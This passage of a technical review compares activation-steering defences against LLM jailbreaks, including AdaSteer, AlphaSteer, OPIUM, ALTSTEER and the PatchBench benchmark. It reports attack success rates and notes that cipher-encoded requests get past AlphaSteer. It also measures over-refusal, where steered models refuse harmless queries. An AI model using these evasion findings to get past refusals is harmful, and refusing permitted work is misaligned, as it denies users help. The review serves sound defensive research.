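The jailbreak, the familiar benign query and the unfamiliar benign query all start equally far from refusal. AdaSteer leaves the familiar benign query unsteered because two large numbers cancel. The unfamiliar one has a lower harmlessness score, so it receives most of the steering intended for the jailbreak.

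The reported results are good. The table shows each model with and without AdaSteer. ASR is averaged over seven types of attack. AlpacaEval compares each reply with the unsteered model's reply, so 50% means equal quality.

| Model | ASR | Compliance, XSTest and OKTest | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.4% → 8.1% | 94.4% → 97.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.6% → 8.3% | 95.0% → 91.1% | 50.0% → 48.4% |
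| Gemma 2 9B | 69.7% → 14.1% | 86.3% → 92.8% | 50.0% → 48.3% |

(The paper prints an average DSR of 38.1% for the unsteered Llama, but its seven scores average 44.6%, which gives the ASR here.)

On Llama and Gemma, AdaSteer lowered both the ASR and over-refusal, which a fixed refusal vector rarely does. On Gemma, however, the success rate of GCG suffixes rose from 10% to 14%. None of these tests involves mathematics, code or other tasks with a single correct answer, which is a larger gap. AdaSteer calculates steering strengths with linear functions and doesn't cap them, so a query far outside the fitted range can get a large push in either direction. This may be why Kwon and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 lost most of its accuracy on mathematics with AdaSteer.

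### Constraining the steering to vanish on benign activations

*AlphaSteer* replaces the product of a strength and a fixed vector with a matrix $\Delta$, which turns each activation into its own steering vector:

$$x \leftarrow x + \lambda\, \Delta x$$

The matrix should give $\Delta x \approx 0$ for a benign activation and $\Delta x \approx r$ for a harmful one. Linear algebra is used to meet the first requirement and regression to meet the second.

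Let $H_b$ be a matrix whose columns are the last-token activations of a sample of benign queries. The aim is $\Delta H_b = 0$, which holds if every row of $\Delta$ is perpendicular to every benign activation in the sample. The set of all such perpendicular vectors is the null space of $H_b$. To find it, AlphaSteer uses the matrix $H_b H_b^\top$, which stays the same size however many queries the sample contains. Both matrices have the same null space, because if $u^\top H_b H_b^\top = 0$, then

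$$\lVert H_b^\top u\rVert^2 = u^\top H_b H_b^\top u = 0$$

and $u$ must be perpendicular to every column of $H_b$. The eigenvectors of $H_b H_b^\top$ with an eigenvalue of zero span this space. With these eigenvectors as the columns of $U$, the projection is

$$P = U U^\top, \qquad P H_b = 0$$

Multiplying an activation by $P$ removes everything that it shares with the benign sample. Setting $\Delta = WP$ then gives $\Delta H_b = 0$ whatever $W$ is, so $W$ is free to serve the other requirement. AlphaSteer fits it by regularised least squares,

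$$\min_W \; \lVert W P H_m - R \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert W P \rVert^2$$

where the columns of $H_m$ are harmful activations and every column of $R$ is the refusal vector $r$. The second term keeps the matrix small to avoid overfitting. The solution has a closed form, so no gradual training is necessary.

In two dimensions, suppose that the benign sample contains (1, 0) and (2, 0). Then

$$H_b H_b^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

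and the projection keeps only the second entry. If the one harmful activation is (1, 2), the projection turns it into (0, 2), which $W$ has to map to $r$. Without the regularisation term, this gives $\Delta x = \frac{x_2}{2}\, r$, where $x_2$ is the second entry.

| Query | Activation | After projection | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, used in the fit | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | $r$ |
| Benign, like the sample | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
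| Benign, unfamiliar | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | $r/4$ |
| Harmful, disguised | (1, 0.2) | (0, 0.2) | $r/10$ |

The benign query at (3, 0) receives no steering at any strength, even though it lies further out than anything in the sample. The unfamiliar benign query receives a quarter of the refusal vector, and would receive the full vector at a strength of 4. The guarantee therefore covers only benign activations that are combinations of those in the sample. The method also doesn't ensure that a disguised attack gets enough steering.

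With a large and varied sample of benign queries, few eigenvalues are exactly zero, so AlphaSteer treats the smallest percentage of them as zero, and the engineer chooses that percentage. As a result, even the sampled queries are steered slightly. Treating more eigenvalues as zero leaves more room to steer harmful queries but protects benign ones less.

The paper compares AlphaSteer with adding the same refusal vector to every query. The ASRs below are averages of the scores for seven attacks.

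| Model and steering | ASR | XSTest compliance | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 50.6% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed vector | 0.0% | 4.0% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaSteer | 7.3% | 91.2% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 79.4% | 97.2% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fixed vector | 0.0% | 71.6% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaSteer | 2.7% | 95.6% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B, none | 75.3% | 82.0% | 79% |
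| Gemma 2 9B, fixed vector | 0.6% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlphaSteer | 1.9% | 79.2% | 79% |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all of the protection and lost at most three points of compliance on XSTest. On a harder set of mathematics problems, accuracy changed by no more than two points. These are the best self-reported figures for any of these methods, though how far they generalise depends on how closely the benign sample resembled the tests.

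The main exception was an attack that writes the request in a cipher. On Llama, the fixed vector stopped every cipher prompt, but 37% of them succeeded against AlphaSteer. The refusal vector was evidently strong enough to stop them, so the learned matrix must have applied too little of it to these prompts, as with the disguised query in the example. The paper lists larger models and reasoning models as untested.

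The results for AdaSteer and AlphaSteer aren't comparable, even though both papers use the same three models and six of the same attacks. The unsteered Qwen2.5 resisted 92% of prompts from AIM, a role-playing attack, in AdaSteer's tests but only 25% in AlphaSteer's.

### Training against the side effects

It is also possible to keep a single vector for all queries and look for one that has little effect on benign queries. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, start from an ordinary refusal vector $r$ and adjust it by gradient descent. Let $z_v(q)$ be the last-token activation on query $q$ a few layers after the point where the software adds $v$. The vector minimises

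$$\lVert z_v(q_{\text{harmful}}) - z_r(q_{\text{harmful}})\rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert z_v(q_{\text{benign}}) - z_0(q_{\text{benign}})\rVert^2$$

averaged over 80 harmful and 80 benign prompts. The first term asks for the same effect as the original vector on harmful prompts, and the second for no effect on benign ones. After every step, the software rescales $v$ to the length of $r$, so the optimiser can't succeed simply by shrinking it.

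The two terms conflict because the model adds the same $v$ in both cases. If the layers in between were linear, $v$ would shift the later activation by the same amount on every query. With the weight $\lambda$ of 0.5 that Aravindan and colleagues use, the best compromise would be two thirds of the original shift on every query, which is no more selective than reducing the steering strength. Any selectivity has to come from the non-linear parts of the layers in between, and both models tested have only four such layers.

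| Model and steering | ASR | ORR | Benign prompts answered in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 32.5% | 4.7% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, refusal vector | 14.1% | 11.6% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, OPIUM | 27.5% | 5.7% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 25.3% | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal vector | 15.3% | 48.1% | 39.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OPIUM | 20.3% | 45.9% | 41.0% |

The benign prompts are deliberately hard cases that resemble harmful requests. The last column is lower than one would expect from the ORR alone because the judge counted partial answers separately.

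On Llama, OPIUM removed about half of the added over-refusal but lost half of the safety gain. Applying the original vector at lower strength might well have done the same, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. The improvement in the ORR is seven prompts out of 318, so chance could also explain it.

The result is more encouraging on Qwen, where OPIUM removed 6.0 of the 6.9 points of over-refusal that the refusal vector had added. With OPIUM, the model answered more benign prompts in full than it did without steering. But OPIUM also removed most of the protection, lowering the ASR by only 5.0 points from the unsteered level, compared with 18.4 for the original vector.

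Aravindan and colleagues acknowledge this loss. They also have no principled way to choose which layer's activations to compare, and every new vector requires repeating the optimisation. All the harmful prompts were direct requests, so the effect on jailbreaks is unknown.

KL-then-steer, which Stickland and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains the model instead of the vector. Before deployment, the developer fine-tunes the model on benign queries to keep its next-token probabilities with steering close to those without it. The developer measures the difference between these probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The model learns to give its usual answers to benign queries despite the added vector, so the operator can then steer it without a gate.

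This approach is less convenient than steering alone because the developer has to train the model first, which changes its weights. Like AlphaSteer's projection, the training uses a sample of benign queries, so the developer would need to test whether the model also tolerates the vector on unfamiliar ones. A model that learns to ignore the vector on benign queries might also partly ignore it on jailbreaks that look benign, so an engineer should measure the ASR again after the training.

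### Changing what a refusal contains

Wrongful refusals would do less harm if they offered the user something useful. In ALTSTEER, Kwon and colleagues combine a gate with steering that makes the model refuse first, then move toward an explanation or a safe alternative. SafeSteer has a similar goal, but without the initial refusal.

The gate computes the cosine similarity between the last-token activation and the refusal vector in every layer, then averages the results. If the average is positive, ALTSTEER steers. Zero is a natural boundary for a cosine, so the gate has no threshold to tune. On Llama 3.1, the gate triggered on 76.5% of harmful queries, and 95.9% of the queries that triggered it were harmful.

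That second figure depends heavily on the mix of queries, and about 39% of those in the test were harmful. The results imply that the gate fires on about 2% of benign queries. If 1% of queries were harmful, it would flag roughly 75 harmful and 210 benign queries out of every 10,000, so most of the queries that triggered steering would be harmless.

A second vector represents helpful refusals. Kwon and colleagues gave the model the same harmful prompts under two system prompts. One asked for a one-sentence refusal, the reason and a safe alternative, and the other asked for the refusal alone. They took the difference in average activations and removed the part that lies along the refusal vector. At token $i$ of a reply of at most $T$ tokens, the two strengths are

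$$\lambda_{\text{ref}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{ref}}^{(0)}\left(1 - \sqrt{i/T}\right), \qquad \lambda_{\text{alt}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{alt}}^{(0)}\left(1 + \sqrt{i/T}\right)$$

For Llama 3.1, $T$ is 512. The refusal strength starts at 1.5 and falls to 0.75 by token 128 and 0 by the last token, while the alternative strength rises from 1.0 to 1.5 and then 2 at the same points. Overlapping the two vectors seems to matter. When Kwon and colleagues applied only the refusal vector during the first sentence and only the alternative vector afterwards, 11 to 12% of replies both refused and offered an alternative, compared with 80 to 96% under the gradual schedule.

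| Model and steering | Replies with an alternative | Of these, share leaking harmful detail | Replies with a safe alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 24.5% | 8.6% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALTSTEER | 74.6% | 18.0% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 89.8% | 6.1% | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ALTSTEER | 90.3% | 8.0% | 83.1% |

Llama usually gives short, fixed refusals, and ALTSTEER nearly tripled how often it offered safe alternatives. Qwen offers alternatives by default, which left no room for improvement. Performance on benign queries barely changed for either model. Llama's GSM8K accuracy fell from 74.6% to 74.3%, and its compliance on XSTest stayed at 93.6%.

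The drawback is that some replies leak details that could help with the harmful goal. The share of all harmful queries for which Llama offered an alternative but also leaked such details rose from about 2% to 13%. Some of these queries may have received a harmful answer without an alternative before, so the net increase in leakage is unclear. Leakage was worse when steering used the alternative vector alone, occurring in 24.9% of the replies that offered an alternative, which supports beginning with a refusal.

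ALTSTEER doesn't strengthen refusal. On the four harmful benchmarks, Llama's refusal rate stayed the same or fell by about a point. The gate's design makes this result likely, because the gate fires when the model's activations already lean toward refusal. A successful jailbreak keeps them from leaning that way, though the harmful prompts in these tests were plain requests, which rarely have that effect. To stop jailbreaks, an operator would need a gate that detects harm instead, but could still use the staged steering to shape the refusals that follow.

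## Measuring the loss of benign performance

Most of the low over-refusal rates reported for gated and adaptive steering come from the teams that proposed the methods, and each team picked its own benign queries. Before deploying steering, an operator should measure the damage to benign performance again on the model and settings they plan to use. This takes several tests, because a test for one kind of damage can easily miss the others.

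### A test procedure

1. Record a baseline. Run the unsteered model on every query in the tests below, with the same chat template, system prompt and decoding settings as the steered model.
2. Run harmful queries, both plain and jailbroken, and compute the ASR. Some of the attacks should be ones that played no part in profiling or tuning.
3. Run ordinary benign queries, ideally a sample of the service's own traffic, and compute the ORR.
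4. Run benign near neighbours, which are harmless queries that share wording or format with harmful ones, and compute a separate ORR for them.
5. Test general ability on benchmarks with known answers, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and on whatever else the service depends on, such as code.
6. Compare the steered replies with the unsteered ones for fluency and relevance.

| Test | Damage it catches | Damage it misses |
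|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries | Weak protection | Any harm to benign users |
| Ordinary benign queries | Broad over-refusal | Refusals that need an alarming word or an unusual format |
| Benign near neighbours | Refusals based on wording or format | Wrong answers given willingly |
| General ability | Lost knowledge and reasoning | Poor open-ended writing, and often refusals |
| Fluency and relevance | Garbled, repetitive or off-topic replies | Fluent answers that are false |

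An evaluation run should include both harmful and benign queries, because a method that does nothing would pass every benign test. General-ability benchmarks often miss refusals because of how they are scored. MMLU, for example, is commonly scored by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters, so a model that would have refused in words can still be scored as correct.

The best way to compare the two models is query by query. Suppose the unsteered model refuses 20 of 1,000 benign queries and the steered one refuses 25. Steering may have added five refusals, or it may have added 15 and removed 10. In the second case, steering has changed whether the model refuses on 25 queries instead of five, and the 15 new refusals may have a common cause that the engineer could fix.

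The judge should also recognise partial answers. In the OPIUM tests by Aravindan and colleagues, the ordinary refusal vector lowered Qwen2.5 7B's rate of full answers by 18 points but raised its refusal rate by only 7. The other 11 points were replies that became partial, which a yes-or-no refusal test would have counted as answers.

A model can comply with every harmless request and still give worse answers. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, CAST left Llama 3.1's compliance on XSTest and OKTest almost unchanged, at 95.0% compared with 94.4% without steering. But its win rate on AlpacaEval, where 50% means equal quality, was 37.7%. ROSE, a defence that changes how the model picks its words instead of steering activations, kept compliance at 90.5% but had a win rate of 2.8%. Comparing answers side by side detects this loss of quality, including the loss of relevance that over-focus causes in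 attention steering.

Perplexity alone is a poor substitute for that comparison because refusals such as "I can't help with that" are fluent English. A model that refuses more could even score better. It makes sense to score fluency only on replies that aren't refusals.

### PatchBench: repairing one failure without breaking its neighbours

Few researchers have systematically tested how steering affects responses to harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. *PatchBench*, published in October 2026 by a team at École Polytechnique in France, does so for four steering methods that other groups invented. It treats steering as a way to repair a model that has answered a particular harmful prompt, and tests whether the steered model refuses that prompt and close variants of it without changing how it responds to similar harmless prompts.

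To collect real failures to repair, the researchers started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets. They removed duplicates, malformed items and prompts with weak harmful intent, then ran the remaining 15,314 on eight open models, which produced 122,512 replies. They used WildGuard, a model that classifies replies as harmful or as refusals, to narrow these to 6,380 candidate failures. A language model then ranked each model's candidates by comparing them in pairs, and the researchers read the top 200 per model and kept the worst 50. Of the 400 confirmed failures in the final set, 38.5% concern weapons, 36% concern cyberattacks, and the rest concern crime, fraud and abuse.

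For each failure, a language model, Mistral Large, wrote 29 neighbours:

- 19 harmful variants, made up of ten paraphrases, two translations, three changes of punctuation, one change of letter case and three versions with spelling or grammar mistakes;
- 5 benign prompts with the same structure as the original but a harmless aim;
- 5 benign prompts that reuse its main harmful words in a harmless context.

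Two scores summarise the replies, and higher is better for both. The harmful neighbour correction score (HNCS) is the percentage of prompts that the model refuses among the original and its 19 harmful variants. The benign neighbour preservation score (BNPS) is the percentage of the ten benign neighbours that the model doesn't refuse, so it equals 100% minus the ORR on those neighbours.

The four methods were AlphaSteer, AdaSteer, CAST and unconditional steering, which adds the same refusal vector to every query. The main tests used Qwen2.5 3B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, each with its own 50 failures. These are the most informative rows, with accuracy on MMLU alongside:

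| Model and steering | HNCS | BNPS | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B, none | 18.2 | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| Gemma 4B, unconditional | 87.1 | 28.4 | 41.2 |
| Gemma 4B, AdaSteer | 87.6 | 86.7 | 54.4 |
| Llama 8B, none | 31.2 | 97.1 | 68.3 |
| Llama 8B, CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | 68.2 |
| Llama 8B, AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| Mistral 7B, none | 32.2 | 99.2 | 62.0 |
| Mistral 7B, AlphaSteer | 73.2 | 95.8 | 51.7 |
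| Qwen 3B, none | 40.1 | 98.6 | 66.5 |
| Qwen 3B, AlphaSteer | 92.5 | 94.2 | 61.6 |

Unconditional steering made Gemma refuse most of the harmful neighbours and more than 70% of the benign ones. AdaSteer reached the same HNCS on Gemma with a far smaller loss of benign performance, so a high refusal rate on harmful queries doesn't require such a large loss.

The unsteered models refused 18 to 40% of the harmful neighbours, even though they had answered every original prompt. Paraphrasing or misspelling a prompt was often enough to make them refuse. An HNCS should therefore always be reported with the unsteered score.

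CAST's result on Llama is the clearest evidence that a general benchmark can miss over-refusal. MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.07 points, while the BNPS fell by 26.3.

The opposite also happened, though the paper discusses it less. On Mistral, AlphaSteer lost only 3.4 points on BNPS but 10.3 on MMLU, and AdaSteer lost 3.2 and 11.9. The steered Mistral still responded to nearly everything but answered exam questions much less accurately, so neither test can replace the other.

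### Differences that matter and differences that don't

The paper gives no error bars because it treats the scores as exact results for a fixed set of prompts. They are exact for those prompts, but an engineer wants to know how the model would do on others. Each BNPS is based on about 500 replies, in groups of ten that stem from the same failure, so it is weaker evidence than replies to 500 independent queries would be. On Mistral, AdaSteer's BNPS is 0.2 points higher than AlphaSteer's, a difference of about one reply. Gemma's loss of 70 points is too large to be a fluke.

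The researchers also had GPT-4o write a second set of neighbours and repeated the tests. The methods ranked the same on both scores when averaged over the four models. The researchers call the differences between the two sets marginal, but CAST's BNPS dropped from 70.8 to 60.6 on Llama and from 76.8 to 66.4 on Gemma. The gate seems to be sensitive to how the neighbours are phrased, and the first set made it look better than it is.

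A supplementary test on Llama-4-Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 109 billion parameters in total, gave a different ranking:

| Llama-4-Scout | HNCS | BNPS |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 18.0 | 98.6 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.7 | 74.8 |
| AdaSteer | 73.6 | 84.2 |
| Unconditional | 62.5 | 94.5 |
| CAST | 44.6 | 94.6 |

On this model, AlphaSteer refused the most benign neighbours, while unconditional steering, by far the worst on the small models, refused few. The run shows, as the paper claims, that the trade-off between the two scores also exists in larger models. But it also means that the ranking on small models is a poor guide to choosing a method for a large one, at least until someone has tested more than one large model.

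### Lexical and structural overblocking

The two groups of benign neighbours separate two reasons for refusing a harmless query. Lexical overblocking is refusal because of words that also occur in harmful queries. Structural overblocking is refusal because of the form of the request, after someone has replaced the harmful aim with a harmless one. An invented example:

| Query | What it tests |
|---|---|
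| How can I open my neighbour's lock using only household items? Give five methods. | The harmful original |
| How can I clean my bicycle chain using only household items? Give five methods. | Structural overblocking |
| Why do locksmiths learn to open locks without a key? | Lexical overblocking |

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) includes a refusal from a steered model that looks lexical. Asked for the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company", Llama 3.1 8B normally explained how to resign on good terms, but with steering it said it couldn't provide that information. The word "sever" is a plausible trigger, but one reply isn't enough to confirm it. Replacing "sever" with "end" would be a quick check. The vector concerned self-awareness rather than refusal, so over-refusal is worth testing for whatever the purpose of the steering.

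In *PatchBench*, the balance between structural and lexical losses depended on the method and the model. Unconditional steering caused heavy losses of both kinds, especially on Gemma and Llama. CAST's losses were more structural on Llama and more lexical on Gemma. AdaSteer made Llama refuse many lexical neighbours.

AlphaSteer on Llama had a low lexical loss and a high structural one. Its BNPS fell by 23.3 points across the two groups, which are equal in size. If nearly all the loss was structural, the refusal rate on structural neighbours rose by up to 47 percentage points. This is plausible because AlphaSteer spares only queries that resemble its benign sample, and everyday instructions rarely include multiple-choice options or ask for five methods, as some of the harmful prompts do. The matrix may have learned to associate the format with harm.

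The two kinds of overblocking need different fixes. To reduce structural overblocking, the profiling data must include harmless queries in the same formats as the harmful ones. Adding harmless queries with alarming words would not help. Popular tests of over-refusal such as XSTest consist mostly of harmless questions with alarming words, so they can miss structural overblocking almost entirely.

Harmful text in retrieved documents can also cause refusals. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions accompanied by three, five or seven documents. Without steering, the model refused 53.4% of the benign questions. Most combinations of documents included at least one that was harmful, so the rate would probably be much lower in a real system. Refusals became more common as the number of harmful documents rose, and requests about chemistry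 were affected most. An operator whose model reads web pages or files should include such cases among the near neighbours, because neither kind of PatchBench neighbour covers them.

### Why the independent results look worse

The AlphaSteer and AdaSteer papers both report very little loss of benign performance in Llama 3.1 8B, which is also one of the PatchBench models. The table shows the percentage of benign queries answered without and with steering.

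| Llama 3.1 8B | Proposers' own tests | PatchBench neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaSteer | 92.4 → 91.2 (XSTest) | 97.1 → 73.8 |
| AdaSteer | 94.4 → 97.9 (XSTest and OKTest) | 97.1 → 65.3 |

Both figures for AlphaSteer could well be right. XSTest mainly tests for lexical overblocking, and AlphaSteer's lexical loss on Llama was low in PatchBench too. The *AlphaSteer* experiments didn't include the kind of query that the method handles badly. Both groups used an absolute steering strength of 0.5 on this model, so strength isn't an obvious cause of the difference, although the choice of layers and the length of the refusal vector may have differed.

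The same reasoning doesn't work for AdaSteer, which lost many lexical neighbours on Llama, because the two groups used different data and layers. Zhao and colleagues fitted the push toward compliance on benign queries from OR-Bench and applied it in all layers. The *PatchBench* version used benign prompts from Alpaca and CoCoNot and applied the push only in the last quarter of the layers. When Zhao and colleagues removed the push, Llama's compliance on XSTest and OKTest fell from 97.8% to 74.4%. If the *PatchBench* version weakened it, some of the loss came from the reimplementation rather than from AdaSteer itself.

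AlphaSteer's loss of about 10 MMLU points on Mistral and Gemma is harder to reconcile with the *AlphaSteer* paper's claim that the method works "without compromising general capabilities". The paper tested utility with XSTest, AlpacaEval and two sets of mathematics problems, on three models that didn't include Mistral or this version of Gemma. Its benign sample also contained 900 mathematics problems from a training set, which probably helped the method preserve performance on mathematics. The PatchBench version's sample had none. MMLU questions, which followed five worked examples in these tests, are not much like everyday instructions, so there was little to keep the matrix from affecting them either.

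If that explanation is right, adding multiple-choice questions to the benign sample might restore most of the MMLU score. This would be easy to test, but the engineer would then need a different benchmark to check whether the model had kept its general ability.

Tuning probably contributed as well. PatchBench chose settings on a validation set by averaging four success rates, two for harmful prompts and two for benign neighbours. The average did not include MMLU, so it did not penalise steering strengths that damaged general ability. However, the validation neighbours were of the same kinds as those in the final test, which should have helped every method score well on the BNPS.

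They chose the strength of unconditional steering to maximise refusals without badly degrading replies, and they describe the method as a control that illustrates the trade-off. The result on Gemma is so lopsided that HNCS and BNPS average 57.8, slightly below the unsteered model's 58.5. Weaker steering would almost certainly have done better. The Gemma figures show how badly a fixed vector can perform and shouldn't be taken as the best it can do.

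Three groups ran CAST on Llama 3.1 8B, and their results show how much depends on the setup:

| Who ran CAST | Benign queries answered | Another measure |
|---|---|---|
| AdaSteer team | 94.4% → 95.0% | AlpacaEval: 50.0% → 37.7% |
| AlphaSteer team | 92.4% → 90.0% | GSM8K: 81% → 0% |
| PatchBench team | 97.1% → 70.8% | MMLU: 68.3% → 68.2% |

The tests differ, but MMLU also contains mathematics questions, so a gate that fired on all mathematics, as the AlphaSteer team's apparently did, should have lowered the MMLU score by far more than 0.07 points. More likely, the teams ended up with quite different gates. Lee and colleagues themselves warn that CAST is "highly sensitive to the choice of hyperparameters". A poor result for someone else's method, or a good result for one's own, may therefore reflect the effort that went into tuning it.

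Errors by the automatic judge don't explain the losses. Three people labelled 202 of the replies, and WildGuard agreed with their majority on 92.6%. It missed 11 of 78 refusals and wrongly flagged 4 of 124 answers. With those error rates, a true refusal rate of $r$ would appear as

$$r_{\text{observed}} = 0.86\,r + 0.03\,(1 - r)$$

With unconditional steering, Gemma had an observed refusal rate of 71.6% on benign neighbours, which would correspond to a true rate of about 83%. WildGuard made the damage look smaller than it was. The researchers assume that the error is the same for every method, but 202 replies are too few to check this. WildGuard could miss more refusals from a method that produces vague or half-hearted ones than from a method that produces standard apologies.

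### Efficacy and specificity

A steering method has efficacy if it changes the behaviour that it is supposed to change, and specificity if it leaves other behaviour alone. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), divide specificity into three parts:

- General specificity: the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity: closely related behaviour stays the same.
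- Robust specificity: that related behaviour also survives unfamiliar conditions, such as an attack.

In a review of 12 earlier works on steering, eight measured fluency or general performance, two tested closely related behaviour, and none tested whether that behaviour survived a change of conditions.

In their own experiments, they steered models in the opposite direction from a refusal defence, to reduce over-refusal. They wanted the models to stop refusing harmless queries that only seem harmful, while preserving the related behaviour of refusing harmful ones. They tested five steering methods on four open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 256 training examples. In the main version, the training data included refusals of harmful queries, or the method protected those refusals in some other way.

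Steering reduced over-refusal, raising compliance with harmless queries like those used in training by 4 to 32 points. The models mostly kept their general ability, except that one trained vector cut Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%. They also still refused most plain harmful queries. But jailbreaks succeeded more often against all four models, even though the methods were supposed to preserve refusal. A developer who tested only plain harmful queries would have missed this increase, which was the most dangerous side effect.

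A benchmark cannot show that steering reduced a model's general ability if the model scored zero before steering. In Goyal and Daumé's tests, the unsteered Gemma 2 2B scored 0% on GSM8K, mainly because it ignored the required answer format, so steering could not lower its score. When they marked the answers more leniently, the steered and unsteered models did about equally well.

For a refusal defence, the roles are reversed. The defence should stop the model from answering harmful queries while preserving its answers to similar but benign ones. A test of robust specificity would then check whether the model still answers those benign queries in conditions not used for tuning, such as another language, a long document or a role-play.

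Steering that affects harmful requests disguised as role-play is likely to affect some harmless requests too. Goyal and Daumé found that harmful queries with a jailbreak in front of them had activations close to those of harmless queries. A test could put the same jailbreak text in front of harmless questions, for example by asking an all-knowing fictional character why leaves turn brown. If the steered model refuses, it is reacting to the role-play rather than the request. *PatchBench* doesn't cover this, because its neighbours leave out instruction-style prefixes.

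### From scores to a decision

An operator needs to know how many users are affected, not just percentages. The table assumes a service that receives 10,000 queries, of which 100 are harmful, 500 are benign near neighbours and 9,400 are ordinary. It applies the PatchBench rates to the first two groups and counts the additional refusals compared with the unsteered model.

| Model and steering | Extra harmful queries refused | Extra near neighbours refused | Near neighbours lost per harmful query stopped |
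|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, AlphaSteer | 52.4 | 22 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 3B, unconditional | 55.5 | 159 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 4B, AdaSteer | 69.4 | 60.5 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 4B, unconditional | 68.9 | 352 | 5.1 |

For AlphaSteer on Qwen, the HNCS rises from 40.1 to 92.5, so the model refuses about 52 more of the 100 harmful queries. The BNPS falls from 98.6 to 94.2, so the model also refuses 22 more of the 500 benign users. Unconditional steering on Gemma makes the model refuse about 69 more harmful queries and 352 more benign users.

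If the operator considers one harmful answer as bad as ten wrongful refusals, both of these options beat no steering at all. But unconditional steering should also be compared with other steering methods. On Qwen, it stops about three more harmful queries than AlphaSteer but refuses 137 more near neighbours, or 44 for each extra harmful query stopped. The operator would accept only ten, so AlphaSteer is clearly better. On Gemma, AdaSteer is better than unconditional steering however much weight the operator gives to a harmful answer, because it stops slightly more harmful queries and refuses far fewer benign ones.

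These rates won't hold in real traffic, because the harmful prompts in PatchBench are variants of the worst failures the researchers could find. In the whole pool of harmful prompts, only 6,380 of 122,512 replies, or about 5%, were candidate failures. If the service's 100 harmful queries resembled that pool, the unsteered model would give harmful answers to about five of them, which is the most that steering could stop. There would still be 22 wrongful refusals, so AlphaSteer would refuse more than four near neighbours for each harmful query it stopped, instead of 0.4. Determined attackers, who retry and use better jailbreaks, would lower this ratio.

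The benign side is equally uncertain. A language model wrote the neighbours to be as close as possible to particular harmful prompts, and real users probably ask few questions that close. The figure of 500 is also an assumption. The operator could replace it by taking a random sample of real queries, having people label those that resemble harmful ones, and testing the steered model on them.

The largest gap in the two PatchBench scores is that they don't measure refusals on the other 9,400 queries. If the ORR on those queries rose by half a percentage point, the model would refuse 47 more of them, more than twice AlphaSteer's 22 among the near neighbours. Detecting such small changes takes large samples. If the steered model newly refuses none of 3,000 ordinary queries, the operator can be about 95% confident that the true rise is below 0.1 percentage points, or about nine of the 9,400.

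Wrong answers could matter more than refusals because a user may never notice a wrong answer, but can ask elsewhere after a refusal. AlphaSteer lowered Qwen's MMLU accuracy by 4.9 points. If 1,000 of the ordinary queries were factual questions and accuracy on them fell by the same amount, the service would give about 49 more wrong answers. The operator should therefore measure accuracy on the tasks users actually bring. Where replies can't be scored as right or wrong, judges should compare steered and unsteered replies without knowing which is which.

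The amount of checking depends on the method. With CAST, an operator can run the gate over logged queries without steering and count how often it fires. If it fires on 1% of the ordinary queries, only 94 of the 9,400 replies can change, and a person could read all 94 in a day. AlphaSteer and AdaSteer have no such gate and may alter any reply slightly, so the operator has to sample from all the replies.
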